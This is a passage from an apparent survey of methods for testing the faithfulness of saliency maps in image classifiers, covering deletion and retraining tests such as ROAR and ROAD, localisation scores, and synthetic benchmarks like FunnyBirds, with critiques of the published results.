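The symmetric gain corrects a flaw, since a method's score should not depend on the level of the random ordering. But it cannot remove every effect of the filling. Scattered black squares disrupt a network's output more than clustered ones, so the damage depends on the map's order, and subtracting one curve from the other does not cancel it. A stable result over the 40 settings is good evidence about those settings but weaker evidence about untried fillings.

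### Picking settings that favour a method

Unstable rankings can also be abused. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice of settings as something an author could optimise. Their first example compares three methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by the area under the MoRF curve, where a smaller area is better.

| Method | Filling with uniform noise | Filling with blur |
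|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Relevance propagation ranks last when the filling is noise and first when it is blur. Both fillings are common in the literature, so a reader would have no reason to object to either.

To search for such cases systematically, Wickstrøm and colleagues listed 18 acceptable settings, made up of three fillings, three numbers of pixels per step, and normalised or unnormalised maps. One search looks for the setting that gives a chosen method its best score. The other looks for the setting that most improves the chosen method relative to its rivals:

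maximise over settings: quality of the chosen method − sum of the rivals' qualities

On small chest X-rays, this search could make any of the three methods come first. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, the gradient map always came first, although one setting reduced its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.8 to 0.45.

The search for a single method's best score produced larger changes, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for relevance propagation on MNIST. Much of that change probably comes from how the score is calculated. Scores of this size suggest that the area is not divided by the number of steps, so removing twice as many pixels per step roughly halves it. The changes in ranking are better evidence because the methods share the same settings in each comparison. But some methods win by small margins, such as 19.55 against 19.95 on the X-rays, and the paper gives no error margins for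 these scores.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks:

mean resilience rank = average over settings of (rank / number of methods)

The best method in each setting gets rank 0. Over all four datasets, relevance propagation averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient map 0.41. The worst possible average is 0.67, not 1 as the paper states, because the three methods are ranked 0, 1 and 2 and the ranks are divided by three. A method ranked by chance would average 0.33, so relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP are barely better than that. Their ranks also vary widely between settings.

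Averaging over settings is worth the extra computation because it is then harder to favor a method by choosing one convenient setting. The result still depends on which settings are included, though. Two of the three fillings here were forms of noise, which gave an advantage to methods that do well with noise. Adding another blur would shift the balance the other way. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. Ranks also depend on which methods are compared, and a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Publishing the score for every setting next to the average would let readers check for problems with both the list and the ranks.

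### Changing every pixel by one level

Another approach avoids fillings altogether. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace pixel removal with a faint adversarial perturbation of the whole image. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, with respect to every pixel value.
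2. Raise or lower each value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, whichever increases the loss.
3. Restore the original values in the order given by the saliency map, most important first.
4. Take the area under the class-probability curve. A high area means that the prediction recovered early.

The test can skip images on which the perturbation fails to change the prediction.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared this test with deletion and two forms of insertion on all 15 combinations of five convolutional networks and three datasets. They included two control maps, one of random values and one from an edge detector. A sound metric should rank the random map last and the edge detector second to last.

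| Test | Edge detector second to last | Random map last | Average Kendall's τ between combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion from black | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

Deletion failed, with the random map scoring better (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310) on average over the 15 combinations. The new test passed both controls every time.

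The new test's advantage in consistency is less impressive. τ varied by about 0.25 around its average, far more than the gap between the new test and insertion from blur. The controls may also inflate the new test's average. If the rankings cover all 16 maps, as the paper's description implies, 29 of the 120 pairs involve a control and are always ranked in the same order. Without those pairs, the average τ would be about 0.30.

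The test has a more basic problem, because it favours gradient maps by construction. For a change this small, the loss is roughly

loss of the perturbed image ≈ original loss + (sum over pixel values of |gradient|)

with the gradient measured per brightness level. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The perturbation raises the loss by 0.6, and restoring the pixels takes away 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The best order starts with the largest gradient, whatever its sign, which is very nearly the order of a gradient map. In the experiments, SmoothGrad came first and the plain gradient map second on all three datasets. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available, but their test rewards maps for predicting the network's response to a perturbation made from its own gradient.

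That response also differs from dependence on a region. Where the response is flat, as in the one-variable example at the start, changing the brightness by one level has no effect, so a map would get no credit in the test for marking an input on which the output depends. The perturbed images have nearly the same distribution of colours as the originals, but the perturbation works because the network responds to them abnormally, so being close to a photograph in brightness does not make the output trustworthy.

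The experiment does not settle the main comparison for perturbation maps, because none of its 16 maps came from a black-box method such as RISE or LIME. The test also requires gradients, so an engineer could not run it on a supplier's closed network.

### What a map claims about the network

All these proposals assume that the rankings should agree, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement is legitimate. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but it is unclear what a heat map claims. It might mean that the bright regions are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that their values predict how far the score will fall.

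They describe a test of faithfulness by three components: the altered inputs it compares with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way it combines the results. Eight published criteria fit this scheme, including these four:

| Test | Altered images | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | Highest-ranked regions replaced | Large drop in the score | Average |
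| Insertion | Only the highest-ranked regions visible | High score | Average |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Drop close to the map's prediction | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of equal size replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger map values | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these tests measure different quantities, not one quantity with different amounts of error, so researchers have to choose between them based on what the explanation is for.

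Their worked example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, calculated against the profile of an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

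The notice should show applicants where they fell short, which favours a reference profile close to the approval threshold. This purpose does not determine how to divide a joint effect. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would suit this applicant, but if either of two factors is enough to cause the penalty, neither would get credit, as with the picture of two dogs.

The argument resolves part of the disagreement between image metrics. Gradient × input can rank first under MoRF and last under LeRF even if both tests are sound. A researcher who needs to know which regions are necessary can ignore the LeRF ranking.

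Specifying the claim under test helps much less when rankings differ because of the filling, the values that replace removed pixels. Tests that fill with noise and tests that fill with blur can both measure whether the highest-ranked pixels are necessary, yet Wickstrøm and colleagues found that they ranked different methods first. Few readers of a heat map want to know what would happen if noise replaced a digit, which is a reason not to treat each filling as defining a separate claim. Most photographs also lack a natural reference like the one that approved applicants provide for a loan application. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of reference is part of the claim or part of its measurement.

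Shanklin and colleagues' scheme also lets a test judge an explanation only by the network's scores on the original and altered inputs, so a drop caused by a crossword-like pattern of black squares counts the same as a drop caused by lost evidence. They argue that the criteria share one standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour on altered inputs. But this follows from the scheme's own rules, which admit only criteria that use this standard and exclude tests that retrain the network.

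The scheme is most useful before a test begins. An engineer who suspects that a wolf classifier relies on snow can state the claim as "the score would fall if the snow were grass", which specifies both how to alter the image and what response to look for. If the ranking of two maps still depends on which picture of grass replaces the snow, the engineer has to average over several pictures or accept that the test cannot rank the maps.

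## Training the network on masked images before testing

A grey patch can lower a network's score just because the training images contained no such patches. After training on many images with grey patches, a network can learn that they carry no information, and a fall in its score is then more likely to reflect the loss of the evidence they hide. Several tests of saliency maps use this idea, but they differ in how they choose the training masks and how much the training changes the original network.

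### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
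4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

A method scores better the faster accuracy falls. ROAR scores the method over a whole dataset, so it cannot evaluate the map of a single image.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and produced 540 modified datasets, some of which kept only the top-ranked pixels. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

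The random ordering shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.5% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, since the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

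Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than the random ordering, on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those maps. The comparison included no black-box perturbation methods such as RISE or LIME.

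### A different network

The retrained network has the same design as the original but different weights, and the saliency maps explain the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the map may be wrong, or other pixels may contain the same information.

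ROAR can give a correct map a bad score when images contain redundant cues. A faithful map of the husky classifier ranks the snow first, so ROAR removes the snow from every picture. The retrained network can then learn to tell the animals apart by their faces and stay accurate, so the map scores badly even though it was right about the original classifier. Similarly, if one of two goldfish in a picture is removed, a retrained network can rely on the other.

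Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label. They ranked the other 12 first, as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held until those 12 features were gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposed the bad ranking. However, all 16 features contained a shared noise term, and a fitted linear model can use the 12 to cancel that noise. A smaller example with a signal z and noise n shows the problem:

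x1 = z + n, x2 = 2z + n, x3 = n

A model that computes (x2 − x3)/2 recovers z exactly. Setting x3 to zero changes its output to z + n/2, so this model depends on x3. A model retrained without x3 can still recover z exactly by computing x2 − x1. ROAR therefore gives x3 no importance, which is correct for the data but wrong for the first model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on generating baseline images, similarly describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than measuring one particular network.

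Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the poor performance of gradient methods to negative values. Suppose grass appears in most pictures of sheep and in some pictures of dogs. ROAR removes the grass from the sheep pictures, because the map ranks it highly there, but leaves it in the dog pictures, where it counts against "dog" and so gets a negative value. Any remaining grass then identifies a dog, and the retrained network can use it, even though both maps were correct.

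Ranking pixels by absolute value avoids this. Squaring produces the same order as taking absolute values. In the 2018 experiments, squaring alone moved the three basic methods from below the random ordering to slightly above it. This supports Cai and colleagues' explanation, although squaring alone improved the results much less than SmoothGrad-Squared did.

### How a mask can reveal the class

Another problem, identified by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. In their example, a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or right. A correct map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with the average colour. The retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the patch, so the pixels marked by a perfect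 map appear to be unimportant.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class available to the retrained network, which limits its accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the image provides beyond the mask, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add to the filled image, and it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in that image.

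Suppose the object is a ball on a plain background, equally often on the left and on the right. The class is then worth one bit. For a map that marks exactly the ball, the terms are:

| Filling | I(x′; C) | I(x′; C given M) | I(M; C) | I(M; C given x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The class can be inferred from the mask in both rows, but the network can detect the mask only when the patch is grey. With the exact background, the retrained network performs at chance, so the map correctly gets a good score.

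Masks alone can reveal much about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Part of that accuracy may reflect the original network's predictions, since each map explains a prediction and its mask can reveal that prediction.

Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad produced the masks that leaked the most information. With average-colour filling, this method ranked worst of four under MoRF, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, and best under LeRF, which removes them last. Leakage would produce this reversal, because high accuracy after retraining worsens a map's ranking under MoRF and improves it under LeRF.

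As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the rest, and retraining only the last layer of the original network. Freezing the other layers keeps the test closer to the network being explained, and using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. However, this test has the same problem, because if the shape of the kept region reveals the class, accuracy rises and the map looks better than it is. A frozen network is less able to learn such shapes, but it may still respond to them.

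Cai and colleagues also defend their test by noting that it ranks integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and plain gradients on three small datasets, as they expected from theory. This is weak support, because the purpose of the test is to check such expectations. On ImageNet, a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked first for ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, integrated gradients alone did hardly better than random.

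### ROAD

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the filling harder to see. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If a missing pixel's direct neighbours have brightness 120, 120, 120 and 60, and its diagonal neighbours 120, 120, 60 and 60, its new value is 420/6 + 360/12 = 100. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations are solved together. Adding a little random noise then makes the exact averaging harder for a network to detect. A small network trained to spot filled pixels identified those filled with the average colour almost perfectly, but made many more errors on pixels filled by this method.

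Rong and colleagues compared how eight gradient-based methods ranked on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test. These are the rank correlations between the versions, where 1 means the same ranking:

| Versions compared | Average colour | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
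| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new filling. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Without retraining, the test also uses the network being explained.

The drawback is that, without retraining, the filling alone must keep the masked images similar to those the network was trained on. Interpolation can also restore the evidence that masking removed, as inpainting does. Better agreement between MoRF and LeRF suggests that ROAD removes a source of error, but the ranking they agree on could still be wrong.

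Both tests are still in use in 2026. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, despite the computation it requires. *What Pixels Are Enough?* applies ROAD in both removal orders. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 and ROAD on ImageNet, and its own method ranks first on both. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) avoids retraining by generating a new version of the input without the content being tested, and as a control it deletes the same number of items at random.

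### Retraining favours compact regions

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop, show that the shape of the mask matters even when it reveals nothing about the class. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained a ResNet-50. These are the accuracies:

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
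|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither mask depends on the network, yet the rectangle gets a far better ROAR score. Scattered gaps do little harm because the remaining pixels still show most of the image, while a rectangle can remove a whole bird. Retraining therefore makes the test favor compact regions instead of scattered pixels, which lowered the score fastest when Wang and Wang masked them without retraining.

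This may explain part of the 2018 result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. A compact map can also easily beat a control that orders single pixels at random.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing saliency maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Still, it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the result of a retrained version of ROAD in 78 of 81. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

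Blurring could also make a map more accurate, because averaging neighbouring values can reduce noise without adding information. The blurring experiment therefore does not prove that ROAR is wrong, but the random rectangles show that at least some of the benefit can come from shape alone. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its ROAR score. This would be useful for *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, whose maps are less speckled than those of ordinary integrated gradients.

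Their theoretical example is more damaging to ROAR. Each image has two pixels, and the label is the value of the first. A rule that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that pixel leaves nothing to learn from. The rule would get the same score even if it were used to explain a bad network that relied only on the second pixel.

### Random training masks

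In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the original network once on randomly masked images, then use the fine-tuned network to test every saliency map. Because the training masks are random, the network cannot learn to infer the class from a mask's shape. During testing, they remove a random part of the top-ranked region, and never more of the image than the training masks removed.

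Zheng and colleagues checked ROAR and F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to a saliency map, assuming that each addition makes the map worse. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards when the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF), so the noisiest map did best. F-Fidelity recovered the expected order only partly, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.60, but did so perfectly on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A preference for compact regions cannot explain ROAR's reversal, because adding noise also scatters the removed pixels. They suggest leakage through the mask and incomplete training as possible causes.

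Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training images to the test even more closely. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide every image into 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on images of which half are intact and half have one random patch replaced by the average colour.
3. For each test image, hide each patch in turn and record how far the class logit falls.
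4. Add up the saliency map's values within each patch, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured falls.
5. Average the correlations over all test images.

For example, in the four-patch network from the section on deletion scores, hiding A, B, C and D lowers the network's score by 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. A map that ranks the patches in that order gets 1, and one that ranks them C, A, B, D gets 0.4.

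Because the score depends only on ranks, a network's general level of confidence does not affect it, and Hesse and colleagues could compare different networks. They tested 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. These are some of the scores for ResNet-50, with and without the fine-tuning:

| Map | Fine-tuned network | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 |
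| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Gradient map, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Grad-CAM scores highest on the original network, but integrated gradients with a noise baseline scores higher than Grad-CAM after fine-tuning. All the scores are low, so even the best map is a poor predictor of the effect of hiding a patch. Taking absolute values lowered integrated gradients' score from 0.196 to 0.111, whereas it helps under ROAR. The drop makes sense because absolute values discard the sign, which indicates whether hiding a patch should raise or lower the logit.

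The rankings depended much less on what filled the hidden patches than deletion-test rankings do. Replacing the average-colour patches with noise or blur, in both training and testing, gave rankings that correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Hiding only one-sixteenth of the image probably contributes to this stability.

### Which networks are easier to explain

Hesse and colleagues found that most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, raised scores. Also removing bias terms, the constants added in each layer, raised them further for almost all methods. Maps of logits scored higher than maps of probabilities, which is to be expected because the test measures the fall in the logit.

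Networks designed to be explainable scored best. B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314 with almost the same accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-33 scored 0.797, but its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50. BagNet classifies an image by averaging the evidence from small pieces of it, each 33 pixels wide. This suits a test that hides one patch at a time, because hiding a patch removes its contribution and leaves most of the others unchanged.

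### What single patches miss

Hiding one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence, as with the two goldfish. Marking both fish then adds little to a map's score, and small changes elsewhere in the image determine the ranking. The test also cannot measure detail within a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to distinguish them well.

This test scores methods against a saliency map made by hiding one patch at a time. A perturbation method that used the same patches and filling on the fine-tuned network would score a perfect 1, so the score measures how well other methods predict that particular map. Hesse and colleagues reply that every simple explanation is an approximation and that no single approximation is correct. This is reasonable, but it means that RISE's low score does not show that RISE is unfaithful. RISE measures something different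 because it averages over images with about half their content hidden, and the fine-tuning did not prepare the network for such images.

Fine-tuning also changes the network, though less than training from scratch. The average difference between the class probabilities of the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 was 0.049, more than a third of the 0.133 difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which are separate designs. A map that is faithful to one version of ResNet-50 may therefore be less faithful to the other.

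One way to avoid this objection is to deploy the fine-tuned network itself. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model to handle masked words and then uses that same model for the task, without losing performance on any of 16 datasets. The approach looks practical for image classifiers too, since fine-tuning on single missing patches raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. But the fine-tuning has to happen before deployment, so it cannot help explain a network already in use.

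## Tests in which the right answer is known

Fine-tuning a network on masked images makes a deletion test fairer, but it changes the network under test. Researchers can instead leave the image intact and compare the saliency map with a region whose importance is already known. They may know it from the way the training images were built, from the wiring of the network itself, or from a person's outline of the object, which is the easiest to obtain but the least reliable.

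### The pointing game and human boxes

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the point where a class's saliency map is highest. The map counts as a hit if that point is inside a human-drawn box around an object of the class, or within 15 pixels of the box. Accuracy is the fraction of maps that are hits, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

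Pointing at the centre of every image is 69.5% accurate on the Pascal VOC photographs. In the 2016 comparison, layer-wise relevance propagation on one network did slightly worse, at 68.1%. The accuracy of pointing at the centre falls to 42.6% on harder images, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another class is also present.

A deeper problem is that the pointing game, like any score based on human boxes, rewards maps that look plausible to people, whether or not they reflect what the network used. In the 2016 paper, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. The paper counts both as misses, but if the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map is right. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of a network that recognises a car by the road under it.

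The RISE paper still reports results on the pointing game. On Pascal VOC, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG-16, compared with 80.0% for the best competing method. With ResNet-50 it scored 88.9%, slightly below the top score of 90.6%. These figures show only that RISE maps usually peak on the object.

Selvaraju and colleagues added a rejection option. They made a map for each of the network's top five predictions and counted a class as rejected if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. This penalises methods that highlight something for every class, but people still decide which classes are present and where.

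Other localisation scores, such as the share of total importance that falls inside the box, use more of the map. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen methods and reports localisation and faithfulness scores separately.

### When localisation and faithfulness disagree

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on a convolutional classifier of brain MRI scans that was 97.9% accurate. The paper's method is related to Grad-CAM, but it weights each location separately and can combine a coarse layer with a finer one.

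| Map | Pointing game (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 0.510 | 0.847 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 0.453 | 0.845 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.465 | 0.823 |

Adding the finer layer greatly improved pointing but worsened the deletion score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that deletion guided by the finer map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing a solid region. But Wang and Wang found that deleting scattered pixels lowered the score faster on VGG-16, so this explanation needs its own test. LayerCAM came second at pointing, although its maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones.

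The two-layer map peaked inside the tumour for 75.1% of meningiomas but only 23.6% of gliomas, although the two types cover a similar area. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses this swelling, which lies outside the doctors' outline of the tumour. If so, a faithful map would score badly on gliomas. Hiding only the swelling would test this directly.

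A map that contains no information can also get a good overlap score. On photographs from Pascal VOC, the researchers thresholded each map at half its maximum and divided the area it shared with the boxes by the area that either covered. The best of the ten maps scored 42.8%. But the boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, so a map that highlights the whole picture would score 44.4%, higher than all ten.

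### Grids and mosaics

A grid test replaces the box with a whole photograph. The researcher joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, makes a saliency map for one class, and calculates

localisation score = positive importance in the target cell / positive importance in the whole grid

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Saliency on the road now counts as correct for "car", because the road is in the same photograph. The test assumes that the network finds evidence for the target class only in the target cell.

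Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made this assumption more plausible by using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The assumption can still fail. In one of their grids, dogs of two breeds were in opposite corners, and features of the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. A faithful map should highlight both dogs, but the test counts highlighting the second as an error.

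*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics in which two of the four photographs show the target class, so a uniform map scores 0.5. It also scores negative importance, which should fall on the other two photographs. For example, a map might place positive importance of 6 on the target photographs and 2 on the others, and negative importance of 3 on the target photographs and 9 on the others. Its precision would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 and its sensitivity 6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67. Sensitivity is meaningful only for methods that produce negative values. Raw RISE values are never negative, so RISE would get perfect sensitivity whatever its map looked like.

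The network was never trained on four photographs joined at sharp edges, so each mosaic as a whole is outside the training distribution. Fresz and colleagues argue that the mosaics stay within it because each photograph comes from the training set.

### Pasted objects and watermarks

Researchers can also control what a network learns to use. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, in every combination, to make 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured the accuracy of both with parts of the picture missing:

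| Test image | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the object classifier clearly depends on the object and the scene classifier on the scene. A faithful method should therefore give the object's pixels more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. The model contrast score is the difference between the average importance of those pixels for the two classifiers. Comparing the same pixels in the same picture also reveals when a map only outlines whatever is conspicuous.

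A graded version of this test varies how informative a dog is about the scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered the scene classifier's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog almost regardless of how much it mattered.

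A pasted dog can be removed without artificial filling, because the original photograph supplies the pixels underneath. However, the known answer is only relative. The dog should matter less to the scene classifier, but nobody knows how much less, and the classifier may have to detect the dog to ignore it.

Yang and Kim did not test RISE, LIME or a sliding square. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) enlarged the benchmark to 80 objects and 100 scenes, but left out perturbation methods because they would take too long on 378,830 images. With 8,000 masks per image, RISE would need about three billion network calls for the full set, but only eight million for a random sample of 1,000 images.

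Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that a second network is essential in such tests. They trained convolutional networks on photographs of cats and dogs, with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

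Five gradient and relevance methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training setting explained at most 3%. If Clark and colleagues had tested only the networks that used the watermark, all five methods would have appeared to detect the shortcut.

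Some of that highlighting could still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when watermarks appeared, so their outputs depended a little on the watermarks. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it carries information about the class, whereas a faithful map should show anything that affects the output. But the networks that learned the shortcut depended on the watermark far more, and the maps barely reflected this difference. The study did not include perturbation methods, so it does not show whether they would do better.

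### FunnyBirds

Software can remove one part of an object from a computer-generated picture without leaving a patch. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used this in *FunnyBirds*, a test they created before their single-patch deletion score. They designed several versions of each of five bird parts (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail) and chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. The software can redraw any bird without its beak, for example, and show the background behind it.

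The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on such images. This avoids the problem in deletion tests of filling the removed region with content unlike the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives those species equal probability, so the label still matches the image.

The total score averages three measures, each between 0 and 1:

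- Completeness checks whether the parts that the map marks as important are enough to identify the species, whether keeping only those parts preserves the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. It also penalises marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.
- Correctness compares the map's total importance in each part with the fall in the logit when that part disappears. It is (1 + rank correlation) / 2.
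- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. The map for each species should give more importance to the parts that belong to it.

These are the total scores for the two convolutional networks in the study:

| Map | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 |
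| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Random importance values would average about 0.5 on correctness and contrastivity, so RISE's 0.62 on ResNet-50 is weaker than it looks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as RISE and Grad-CAM score lower because the parts are small. LIME's low totals are also misleading, because this test used LIME only to mark superpixels as important or not, which gave it no useful importance values for correctness and contrastivity. Its completeness was similar to that of integrated gradients.

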